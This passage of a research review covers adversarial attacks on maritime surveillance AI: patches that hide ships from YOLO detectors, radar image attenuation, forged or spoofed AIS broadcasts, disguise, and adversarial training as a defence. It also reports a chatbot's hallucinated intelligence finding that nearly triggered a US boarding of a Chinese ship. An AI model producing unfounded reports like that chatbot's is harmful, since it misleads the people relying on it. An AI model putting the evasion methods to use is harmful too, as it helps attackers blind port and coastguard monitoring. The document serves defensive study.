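Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, measured how well patches hide ships in overhead images. They used HRSC2016, a public collection of 1,061 high-resolution images with 2,976 ships, and trained three YOLOv5 detectors of increasing size (N, S and M). They built a patch for each detector and added it digitally to the ships.

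The patches succeeded 49.3% to 58.0% of the time, depending on the detector. Recall fell from 99% to between 36% and 44%. Covering part of a ship with anything might make it harder to detect, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with patches of random noise. These succeeded only 7.1% to 10.5% of the time, so most of the detection failures were caused by the pattern rather than the covering.

They also tried each patch on the two detectors for which they had not built it. In the table, the diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the white-box results:

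| Patch built on | Success on M | Success on S | Success on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 54.1% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| S | 34.5% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| N | 31.3% | 41.9% | 58.0% |

Patches therefore kept much of their effect on a different model, with success rates from 31.3% to 49.9%. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places, and for patches built on M and tested on N, the text implies 39.7% instead of 49.9%. Using the lower figure would hardly change the range, because patches built on S reached 49.5% on N.

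Liu and colleagues call these tests black-box, but all three detectors belong to one family and were trained on the same images, so the tests would be grey-box under Reifschneider's definitions. The results provide little evidence about detectors with a different design.

Losing half of all ships is a lot, but Liu and colleagues describe their success rate as relatively low compared with attacks on everyday photographs. They attribute this to the size of ships, because a patch covers only a small part of the hull and leaves visible the features the detector relies on. Their main improvement to the method raised success by 12 percentage points on M and 1 point on S, but did not help on N.

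They did not print a patch or photograph one from above, which would be awkward because a patch for a large ship would have to be many metres across. They also left out the smallest objects so that each ship had room for a patch. That omission matters for monitoring like Skylight's because the sharpest Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide. A 100-metre ship is about ten pixels long, and a smuggler's boat may be one or two.

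### Boats seen from the shore

Reifschneider's experiment is closer to the situation of a port under threat. He trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, including 261 of hostile USVs. Two were YOLO11 models, which he used to develop his patches. The third, RT-DETR, has a different design and represented a system the attacker knows nothing about. Without patches, the detectors found 91% to 96% of the USVs in the shore-camera test images.

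He added the patches digitally to the hulls and counted how often a boat that the detector had previously found disappeared:

- White-box: 18% on the small YOLO model and 23% on the large one
- Grey-box (built on one YOLO model, tested on the other): 18% to 29%
- Black-box (tested on RT-DETR): 5% to 8%

Grey-box attacks cannot really be better than white-box ones, and the overlap reflects the small samples. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so the white-box result of 18% is 6 boats out of 33. The fall on RT-DETR is larger, as one would expect if a patch exploits features that related models share. The detectors already missed 4% to 9% of USVs that carried no patch, and the black-box patch, which was designed without knowledge of the system, added about as many misses again.

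Reifschneider also designed patches to make the detector report a hostile boat as a harmless type, but none of 420 attempts succeeded. The detector usually still reported a USV, and when it didn't, it didn't report a fishing or recreational boat either.

This result is surprising because Reifschneider used a method with which Shapira and colleagues had made a detector report a car as a bus in over 90% of trials, both digital and physical. He suggests that smaller targets, scarcer training data, or different detectors and viewing conditions may explain the difference, but he did not test these explanations separately. He also tested only one patch design, and the 420 attempts reused the same few dozen images, so a different patch may still work. So far, tests of patches against shore cameras give no evidence for the most dangerous outcome for a port, which is that its cameras report a hostile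 boat as harmless.

### Altering a radar image and altering a radar echo

A printed pattern has no effect on SAR, which records radar echoes, not colour. A bright pixel means something at that spot reflected strongly towards the satellite.

This leaves two ways to attack. The attacker can edit the pixels of the finished image, as the gradient methods assume. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* notes that this would require breaking into the SAR system, which it calls "hardly feasible" in practice. The attacker can instead change the echoes, by placing reflecting objects on or near the target or by transmitting a jamming signal.

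Anyone who changes the radar echoes lacks the fine control over pixels that gradient methods depend on. One reflector affects several neighbouring pixels, and its echo varies with the satellite's viewing angle. Many of the images that a gradient method would find are therefore physically impossible to produce. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) addresses this problem by allowing only changes that false objects near the target could cause. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks meant to work from different viewing angles. The 2023 paper still edited pixels to imitate the objects, and both papers concern models that recognise a target, not detectors that search the sea for ships.

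Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked ship detectors by darkening each ship in a radar image in a calculated pattern, because a pasted patch looks out of place. Mean average precision on a YOLOv5 detector fell from 97.9% to 37.2%. The share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false detections rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. An analyst would lose many real ships while having to sort through false ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also transferred to five other YOLO models.

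The fall is large, but the experiment does not show how much of it the pattern caused. A darker ship is harder to detect with or without a pattern, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a control test in which they dimmed the ships by the same amount without the pattern. Liu and colleagues ran a comparable control with random patches. The extra false detections suggest that the pattern did matter, since dimming alone should not produce them. The comparison with older attacks is less informative because Zhang and colleagues placed their own patches on the ships and the older ones at random, so many of the older patches presumably covered open water.

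The test used 100 images and was entirely digital. Zhang and colleagues describe, but did not build, a physical version in which a jamming signal would combine with the real echoes to produce the same dark pattern. Their attack removes brightness, but a transmitter adds a signal, which can darken a ship only if it cancels part of the real echo. That takes far more precision than hiding the ship in noise, which is the usual purpose of jamming.

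### Radar displays, sonar and X-ray scanners

The distinction between image and echo also applies to the radar on ships and shore stations. In their 2025 paper, Walter and colleagues ran separate detectors on Bauza's camera images, recordings of its radar screen, and its AIS display. They then altered the images of the radar and AIS displays to make the detectors report vessels that did not exist, using an evolutionary algorithm that did not need the models' gradients.

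Over 100 scenes, the detectors' average confidence in the false vessels was 0.69, well above the threshold of 0.3. Saving the images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, reduced the average to 0.33. In a separate experiment, patches made with full access to the camera's detector produced false vessels with an average confidence of 0.50.

Walter and colleagues changed pictures of a radar screen, not radar echoes, so their result applies to software that reads a display. An attacker would need access to the boat's internal data to repeat it. The result does not show that anyone can create the same false contacts from outside the boat by adversarial means.

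There is less research on sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a review, describes an attack on images from side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed with sound. The attack uses a standard model of how rough surfaces scatter energy, so the changes resemble something a real surface might return. The review also covers work that adds adversarial noise to spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Both attacks are reasons for caution about sonar classifiers, but this work did not test whether an attacker in the water could hide a diver or an underwater vehicle from a port's sensors.

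Ports also use X-ray machines to inspect cargo, and the nearest evidence comes from security scanners for prohibited items. *X-Adv* (2023) designed objects that someone could manufacture and place among the scanned items, where their shape and material would confuse the detector. These objects reduced the detector's mean average precision by as much as 60%, and adding more of them made the attack stronger. This is among the better evidence that an attacker can manipulate an image without editing it. But a shipping container holds far more material than a bag, so the result may not carry over to cargo scans.

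### Unknown models and rough seas

Sceptics object that these attacks depend on knowledge of the model and on calm, clear conditions, and that a real attacker can count on neither. The evidence mostly supports them on the need for knowledge of the model. Walter and colleagues considered patches one of the most likely attacks on Bauza, partly because earlier research had found that patches transfer fairly well between models. Reifschneider's result of 5% to 8% on an unfamiliar model design suggests that patches may not transfer well for boats seen from shore.

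However, an attacker may be familiar with the design. Bauza's software used a YOLO model, and so did Lee and Lee, Liu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. These models are free, fast and popular, so an attacker who guesses that a port's cameras run one has a fair chance of being right. The grey-box figures would then apply. Anyone who can buy the same commercial system as the port can test patches on it in private. A port can easily gain some protection by using a less common design and keeping quiet about which one.

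Bad weather protects against adversarial patches less than sceptics suppose. Reifschneider simulated glare, spray, rough sea and other effects at increasing severity. In the worst glare and spray, patches hid boats up to 22 percentage points more often, even though he excluded images in which the weather alone had hidden the boat. Rough sea made little difference, and the patches' success rate against RT-DETR never rose above 16.7%. Glare and spray probably make patches more effective because they already lower the detector's confidence. Consistent with this, the patch that Walter and colleagues tested on Bauza's detector in rain, waves and difficult light hid a vessel that the detector had found with a confidence of only 0.57.

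These effects came from software, though. In the Plymouth backdoor test, real salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the printed trigger, and a patch also depends on what the camera captures. Neither Reifschneider nor Liu and colleagues photographed a printed patch on a real vessel, so the net effect of weather on patches is unknown.

A more serious difficulty for the attacker is that the patch has to keep working as the boat approaches. Reifschneider tested single images, but a shore camera records an approaching boat repeatedly. If the detector missed the boat in 29% of images, and each miss were independent of the others, the boat would escape five images in a row only about once in 500 approaches. If instead the patch worked on some boats in every image and on others in none, 29% of boats would escape throughout. The actual rate is probably between these two, because successive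 images are similar but the distance and angle keep changing. A satellite may photograph a ship only once in several days, so a single miss can be enough, but a patch that works against satellite images is also much harder to build.

Image manipulation is easier to attempt than poisoning but, on present evidence, less effective. The printed trigger at Plymouth caused a real collision because the model had learned to respond to it. A patch has to exploit weaknesses already present in a model that has not been poisoned. In the best maritime test from the shore, the patch failed at least 70% of the time on images without simulated glare or spray, though less often when these were severe. The attacker must also cover the hull with a conspicuous pattern, and it may be simpler to paint the boat to look like something else.

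## The case that false broadcasts and disguise matter more than attacks on the model

An attacker can broadcast a false position, switch off the transmitter or repaint a hull without knowing which model, if any, is analysing the data. An adversarial patch, by contrast, depends on knowing the detector or guessing it well, and poisoning depends on access to the training data. Deceiving the sensor also still works after the developer replaces the model with a better one. Smugglers and sanctions evaders had reasons to mislead coastguards long before coastguards used AI, so they have had time to practise.

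### Which AIS fields can be false, and why receivers accept them

An AIS message combines information from several places, and each can be wrong for a different reason:

| What the ship reports | Where it comes from | How it becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number, name, type | Someone types it into the unit | A mistake or a lie |
| Destination and other voyage details | The crew enters them | A mistake, a lie or neglect |
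| Position | A satellite-navigation receiver | Interference with the receiver, or an invented message |
| Course and speed | The receiver and the ship's instruments | The same, or a faulty instrument |

Reifschneider describes the name and vessel type as unreliable in practice even when nobody intends to deceive.

An AIS receiver checks each message only for damage. Levy and colleagues explain that a message carries a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so that the receiver can discard one garbled by radio noise. The method of computing the code is public, so a false message can carry a correct checksum. AIS messages have no digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key could produce. US regulations restrict who may run a private AIS shore station, but the receiver has no means of enforcing them.

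AIS displays show virtual markers as well as ships. Authorities use these markers, which exist only as broadcasts, to indicate hazards and restricted areas. A camera cannot distinguish a false virtual marker from a genuine one, because it would show empty water at either position.

Transmitting nothing is simpler still, and the reason for the silence is often unclear. The smaller class of AIS unit transmits at lower power and less often than the units on large ships, and some of these units have to wait for a free moment on the radio channel, so reports may become rarer in crowded waters. A gap in the record can mean that the crew switched the unit off, that the boat went out of range, or that the channel was busy. It can also be hard to tell whether a silent boat is required to transmit. Levy and colleagues note that the European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels over 15 metres, but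 a 14-metre boat and a 16-metre boat look much the same in a satellite image with 10-metre pixels. Reifschneider, who is concerned with hostile small craft, expects the attacker to transmit nothing, as many legitimate small boats do. Screening ships by their AIS history and registry records may work for merchant vessels near a cable, but it is of no use against such an attacker.

### Honest ships in the wrong place

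A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to, because satellite-navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ship's receiver and are therefore easy to interfere with. Jamming masks them with noise, so the receiver loses its position or computes a poor one. Satellite-navigation spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, from which the receiver computes a false position that may look plausible. The AIS unit then broadcasts the wrong position under the ship's real name.

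If every ship digitally signed its AIS messages, a receiver could reject messages from an impostor, but it would still accept a wrong position from an honest ship, because the signature would be genuine. Signatures would also not stop a captain from lying about his own ship.

The two also look different on a map. A lying captain changes the reported position of one ship while the surrounding traffic behaves normally. Interference can shift the reported positions of every ship within range at once, sometimes onto land, and whoever causes it may be targeting drones or aircraft rather than ships. An analyst who sees forty ships jump together can be fairly sure that interference is the cause, but still won't know where the ships are.

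### How large the problem is

Official sources more often report a trend than a total. EMSA, for example, reports that interference with navigation has become more frequent. The survey by Levy and colleagues appeared in May 2026 but covers publications only up to November 2024, so it does not provide a count for the past two years.

Pole Star, which sells ship-tracking services and so has a commercial interest in the problem, has put the number of spoofing incidents at 280,123. The figure may still be right, but it means little without a definition of an incident. Suppose interference displaces 200 ships for six hours, and each reports its position every 10 seconds. That could be counted as one event, 200 affected ships or 432,000 false messages, and the last number is larger than Pole Star's whole total. A count of "spoofing" may also mix captains who deliberately send false data with ships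 whose receivers someone else has deceived, and these call for different responses.

General statistics on cyberattacks are a poor substitute for counts of false broadcasts. Levy and colleagues cite a study by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, of transport-sector incidents between January 2021 and October 2022. Attacks that overload computers with traffic made up 53% of the incidents and ransomware 19%. Someone who broadcasts a false position does not break into anything, so a count of intrusions and disrupted computers would probably miss most such cases. The evidence shows that false positions are common enough to be a routine problem for monitoring, but not that they have grown by any particular factor.

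### Tracks that look normal, and traffic that all looks odd

One common design for a model that flags unusual AIS tracks predicts each position from the earlier ones and compares the prediction with the report:

- score = the average distance between predicted and reported positions
- raise an alert if the score is above a threshold T

The developer sets the threshold T so that only a small share of ordinary voyages, say 1%, causes an alert. The score measures how unusual a voyage is, not whether it took place, so an invented voyage that resembles thousands of real ones gets a low score. It may even score lower than a real voyage, because real ships drift, avoid each other and wait for a berth.

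Some models compare a vessel's track with what is normal for its type, since a trawler turns back and forth where a tanker would sail straight on. Reifschneider points out that the type usually comes from the same AIS message as the track. An attacker who controls the transmitter therefore controls both.

He also tested how well checks on tracks detect attacks that look like ordinary motion. He took recorded AIS tracks of harmless vessels approaching a site, kept the first part of each, and replaced the rest with a simulated attack run. A check that looked only at speed flagged 12% of the direct runs at moderate speed by vessels labelled as recreational, presumably because many pleasure boats go just as fast. A check on how quickly the vessel was closing on the site did much better.

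These simulated boats moved as their tracks indicated, so the test covered deceptive behaviour but not false messages. Someone who invents AIS reports has more freedom, because the false track need not lead to the target or match what the boat can do. The claim that false messages defeat track models is therefore inferred from how the models work and from this related result. A direct test would have to feed false tracks to a trained model and report the share it flagged at a stated false-alarm rate.

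The opposite failure, a flood of false alerts, does not require a convincing track. Suppose a stretch of sea has 1,000 ships, 10 of them smuggling, and a model flags 8 of the smugglers and 1% of the honest ships. Analysts receive about 18 alerts, of which 8 are right. Now suppose interference displaces 300 of the honest ships and the model flags them all. The model is no worse at recognising smugglers and still flags the same 8, but they are now among about 315 alerts. If the analysts can investigate 50 alerts a day and have no better way of choosing, they will find one smuggler, perhaps two.

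The analysts could reasonably raise the threshold or suppress alerts from the affected area, but a smuggler who knows they do this has a good reason to sail there. Interference not aimed at the monitoring system can therefore harm it as much as a targeted attack.

### Disguise and the correct label

For cameras, the case rests on Reifschneider's comparison of adversarial patches and physical disguise as ways to get a hostile boat past a port. A patch that hides the boat from the camera leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection, which can raise an alarm. Getting the model to label the boat as harmless would avoid that mismatch, but none of his 420 patch attempts did so. He argues that a physical disguise can achieve this without any access to the model.

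The precedent is the Houthis' use of uncrewed boats in the Red Sea. According to the sources Reifschneider cites, the early ones were mostly patrol boats fitted with a warhead, and later attacks also used purpose-built craft and fishing vessels. The fishing vessels resembled the civilian boats that sail that coast daily. One converted patrol boat reached 45 knots with a 454-kilogram warhead. At 40 knots, a boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes, which leaves little time to inspect each fishing boat in a crowded approach.

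If the attacker uses a real fishing boat, a detector that labels it "fishing boat" is correct. The mistake is to assume that a fishing boat is harmless, and training the detector on correctly labelled images cannot fix that. A human lookout is no safeguard either, because a good disguise is designed to fool people. Such a disguise will probably fool a detector too, since the detector learned its classes from labels that people assigned.

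However, Reifschneider tested patches but not disguised boats. He evaluated the defence by assuming that the camera had already labelled the boat harmless, then checking whether its motion would reveal it as a threat. The comparison is therefore between patches that failed in tests and a disguise that was assumed to work. His detectors had a class for hostile USVs, trained on only 300 labelled craft, and they might still have put a badly converted boat in it. The Red Sea cases show that attackers use disguise, but Reifschneider does not cite them as cases in which an AI detector was in use.

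The assumption is still fair for a real fishing boat, which needs little conversion to pass as one. It is weaker for a purpose-built craft disguised as a yacht, because low freeboard, an odd silhouette or the lack of a crew might reveal the disguise at close range. A fairly inexpensive test with photographs could measure how often such a disguise works and at what distance it fails.

### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

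In *The Data Is the Target*, an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that armed forces which depend on AI analysis give their enemies a reason to corrupt the data behind it. They illustrate the risks of combining data from different sources with a 2026 report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran (partially reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire).

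The story comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive of 18 September based on unnamed sources. *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, from Israel National News, gives the fullest summary. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

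Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

These accounts describe a chatbot that reached a false conclusion. None suggests an attack or mentions a forged manifest, tampering or an adversary who wanted the ship boarded. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual term for false output that a language model makes up, and reports, citing CNN's sources, that similar errors had happened before.

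CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the US military's own AI platform, as a possibility but does not confirm it. All of the later accounts draw on CNN, so they do not independently corroborate its report.

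The episode is therefore weak evidence about deception at sea and no evidence about attacks on vessel detectors. It is relevant to what happens after a false claim enters the system, because commanders received the finding in the same format as any other intelligence report and treated it as accurate. Someone who planted a false manifest or a false AIS history might plausibly benefit from the same trust without knowing anything about the chatbot, though that did not happen in this case.

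### Scale, concealment and combination

One argument for worrying more about attacks on the model is that a poisoned dataset or starting model could affect every port that uses a detector built from it, whereas a repainted hull or a captain's false broadcast disguises only one vessel, so the deception has to be repeated for each. Interference with satellite navigation is an exception, because a single transmitter can shift the reported positions of many ships, but everyone in the area is likely to notice.

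Their second point is that attacks on the model can be harder to detect. A false AIS message stays in the archive, where a satellite image or another receiver's log may expose it months later. A backdoor can pass the developer's tests and leave nothing to find until someone uses it. Records of real incidents contain only what somebody noticed, so they will make crude deception look more dominant than it is. This bias does not show that hidden attacks are numerous. A port that has to set priorities has documented cases of disguise, but only a small number of experiments on model attacks, in which the attacker often had generous access.

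An attacker can also combine the methods. Hiding a boat from one sensor tends to make that sensor's data conflict with data from the others, and a second deception could remove the conflict. For example, a boat disguised as a fishing vessel can also broadcast that it is one, so the camera and the AIS receiver both record the same false identity. The false broadcasts may also contaminate the archives used to train later models.

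However, if an attack needs both a patch to hide the boat and a false broadcast to explain the radar track, it fails whenever the patch fails, which was most of the time in Reifschneider's tests. An attacker who can obtain an ordinary fishing boat gains little by adding a patch. A patch is more attractive for a vessel that cannot pass as harmless, such as a warship, but a warship's hull is very large and difficult to cover.

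## How adversarial training works, and the case for relying on it

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights until its output is correct despite the attacks. This may stop a pattern on a hull, or a faint change to a satellite image, from making a detector miss a ship, but it does nothing against false broadcasts or disguise.

### The objective and one training step

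Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

- choose θ to minimise the average, over all training images x with labels y, of the maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over every allowed change δ

As before, θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The developer must choose which changes to allow, for instance any change that alters no pixel by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* why this objective is appealing. If the loss is low even for the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model. This reasoning does not cover changes outside the limit.

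No program can try every δ, so it approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent, the attack that takes many small steps. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and attack each one, using the model's current weights.
2. Run the model on the attacked images and compute the loss against the correct labels.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss.

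The program then discards the attacked images. When the same photograph comes up again, it builds a new attack, because the weights have changed.

In the weighted-sum model from the discussion of image attacks, the attack cut the confidence in "ship" from 73% to 27%. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, it is 0.31 for the clean image and 1.31 for the attacked one. Adversarial training updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image. The attack lowered the score by 2, and this drop is proportional to the average size of the weights (0.02), so the update shrinks weights that add little to the correct answer. If the average size fell to 0.01, the same attack could lower the score by only 1. However, the pixels whose weights shrank would also count for less in clean images.

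Mądry and colleagues checked whether the approximation was good enough by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were all similar. This suggests that the attack comes close to the worst case, although it does not rule out a rare, much worse change that the search missed.

### Why a fixed batch of attack images is weaker

People also use the term "adversarial training" for a simpler procedure, in which the developer attacks a finished model once, adds the resulting images to the dataset with their correct labels, and trains again. This takes much less computation, but the added images are the worst case only for the old weights. An attacker can use the new model's gradient to find changes that the added images do not contain. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, also notes that adding attack images to the dataset gives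 no guarantee against new kinds of attack, whereas the objective above covers every change of the stated kind.

Rebuilding the attack at every training step does not help much if the attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method. With a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images this method produces but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

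A tester can make the same mistake as the developer. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They then tested it with attack images built on different models, using the same seven-step attack each time:

| Model used to build the attack images | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
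|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| A separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 50.0% |

An attacker with full access could defeat the defence on many of the images, and a 20-step attack lowered the accuracy further, to 45.8%. Tests using only images built on the ordinary copy, however, would make the defence look nearly perfect.

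### The case for relying on it

Operators use a model the same way after adversarial training as before. It needs no extra computation for each image and no extra sensor, which matters most where a satellite image is the only observation of a vessel. The protection also doesn't depend on keeping the training method secret, because an attacker who knows it still has to find a change that fools the model.

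Many other defences stopped existing attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. For example, a defence may make the gradient hard to compute without removing the model's weaknesses, so an attacker who finds another way to search can still exploit them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that later work showed many proposed robust training methods were ineffective.

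Adversarial training has a better record. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences against the same set of white-box and black-box attacks. On its CIFAR-10 list from late 2020, the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the figure they had published three years earlier. Four other defences scored between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than the 0% scored by a network with no defence.

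The leaderboard does not use adaptive attacks, because these have to be designed for each defence and so cannot be standardised. RobustBench tries to compensate by restricting the kinds of defence it accepts. Its scores are therefore good evidence, but a particular model's score could still be too high. 44% is also low in absolute terms, and Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

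### The price in ordinary accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show why resistance to attack can reduce accuracy on clean images. Suppose a classifier sorts objects into two classes, +1 and −1, using two kinds of feature. One solid feature has the value +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. The other 10,000 features are weak, and each varies randomly with a variance of 1 around an average of 0.03 times the true class. In a ship image, the solid feature might be the outline of the hull and the weak ones faint regularities in texture.

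A single weak feature is almost useless, because its noise is about 33 times larger than its signal. But averaging 10,000 of them cuts the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.03. The average has the right sign unless the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training favours this classifier over one that relies on the solid feature.

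Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. For an object of class +1, the attacker can lower the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same shift lowers the solid feature only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that relies on the solid feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

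A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature still has to trade accuracy on clean data against accuracy under attack. On clean data the solid feature is wrong for 5% of objects, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time must go against it in at least four-fifths of those cases. After the attack, the 95% of objects whose solid feature is right look just like those cases, because the solid feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. The classifier therefore goes against the correct feature for at least four-fifths of these objects, and its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19%. If its accuracy on clean data is 96% instead, the limit rises to 76%.

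Tsipras and colleagues built their example so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. This trade-off may be weaker for real ships, since people recognise them well and aren't fooled by faint changes to the pixels. In experiments with small training sets, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it only as the training set grew. A developer with few ship images may therefore lose less accuracy on clean images than the theory suggests.

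### Why robust models can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that differ in the average values of d features, with a lot of random noise around those averages. In their setup, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data. A classifier that can also withstand adversarial changes of a fixed size needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, whatever training method the developer uses.

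This is because a classifier trained on very few examples has a small error in each of its weights. On a clean image, these errors partly cancel, as random noise did in the weighted-sum model, but an attacker can make them all add up. The developer can shrink each error by averaging over more examples, but cutting the errors to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, whose square root is about 55. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, whose square root is about 1,100. This difference suggests that the problem may get worse as images get larger. It can't be used to estimate how much more data a ship detector needs, because the formula has unknown constants and real images are far more regular than random noise.

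Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same shortage in practice. An adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all of its attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of attacked images it had not seen. It scored about 87% on clean unseen images, so it had learned the classes, but much of its resistance to attack did not carry over to new images. For handwritten digits the gap was small, and accuracy under attack was about 90%. Those images are almost purely black and white, so a model can remove a small change by rounding each pixel to black or white.

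Labelling is often the expensive part of data collection, so researchers tried adding unlabelled images. An ordinary model predicts the labels, and the developer then uses the images for adversarial training. RobustBench's 2020 list shows how much extra data can help. The best network trained without extra data scored 57.14% under attack, and one of the same design trained with it scored 65.87%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%.

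Training on synthetic images has raised scores further. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces later rows of the leaderboard. Two entries from 2023 were each trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. They scored 70.69% and 71.07% under attack and about 93% on clean images. The attacks still made the higher-scoring network misclassify about 24% of the images it had classified correctly without an attack.

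*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that a larger training set can sometimes lower a robust model's accuracy on clean images. A program that generates synthetic ships to enlarge the training set would itself have to learn from the scarce examples of real ships.

### What changes for a detector

A detector's loss is the sum of a location loss and a class loss, and an attack can raise one while lowering the other. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the class loss by 3 units and lowers the location loss by 2, an attack on the total loss will brighten it, making the label worse but the box slightly better. Training on the resulting image does little to protect the box. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), which extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors, analyses these interactions. One way to handle them is to build a separate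 attack for each loss and train on whichever raises the total more.

Developers usually start with a backbone, the part of a detector that turns an image into features, already trained as a classifier. *FROD* (2023) found that simply inserting an adversarially trained backbone was not enough to make a detector robust. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found such a backbone essential, provided the developer then also trains the detector adversarially. The findings are compatible, and they suggest that developers with little data might benefit from borrowing a robust backbone trained on other images. They would still have to check its origin, because it could contain a backdoor.

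Training against patches requires a different objective, because the limit on how much each pixel can change no longer applies. The training program has to build patches that work on average across viewing conditions, as an attacker would, and keep building new ones as the model's weights change. A developer who trains only against faint changes to the whole image has no strong reason to expect protection from patches.

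### Recent results for detectors

The most systematic recent comparison is by Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They took detectors trained on everyday photographs, trained them further on attacked images, and tested them on several digital attacks. They left out patches because what patches require of an attacker is not comparable with what faint changes require.

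The table gives the mean average precision, in per cent, of YOLOv3, an older YOLO model. The OSFD attack disrupts both bounding boxes and classes, while EBAD and CAA mainly make the detector assign the wrong class. The EBAD results are for its strongest version.

| Further training on | Clean images | OSFD | EBAD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
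| EBAD images | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |

The mixture lost less than three points on clean images and did well against all three attacks, including CAA, which was not in its training set. When Winter and colleagues cut the share of CAA images in training from 100% to 25% and used clean images for the rest, the score on clean images rose by only about two points, but the score against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

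These are the best figures in the comparison, but they probably overstate how well the defence works. Winter and colleagues describe testing the retrained detectors on the same fixed batches of attack images as before, not on attacks rebuilt for the new weights. The CIFAR-10 network scored 86.0% in a similar test, but attacks built on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The detector trained on OSFD images did slightly better on images carrying a mild CAA attack (73.9%) than on clean ones (73.5%), so the attack had evidently stopped working on it. The results are good evidence of protection against an attacker who copies an old, public model, but weak evidence of protection against one who obtains the retrained model.

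The choice of detector can matter as much as the training, at least against transferred attacks. Without adversarial training, six of the seven detectors that Winter and colleagues tested lost 84% to 93% of their mean average precision to the OSFD attack built on YOLOv3. The other, a recent design called DINO, lost 27%. But Winter and colleagues did not build any of the attacks on DINO, so its resistance to a white-box attacker remains untested.

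### Attacks outside the training set, and the cost of covering them

Adversarial training protects best against the changes used in training. In the comparison by Winter and colleagues, a detector trained on EBAD images scored 66.0% against EBAD but only 49.4% against OSFD. One trained on a single fixed pattern applied to every image scored 27.3% against OSFD. The size of the change also matters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a network for handwritten digits held up well against changes within the size limit used in training but failed sharply soon beyond it. Walter and colleagues criticise defences in general for often countering only one type of attack, and only under limited conditions.

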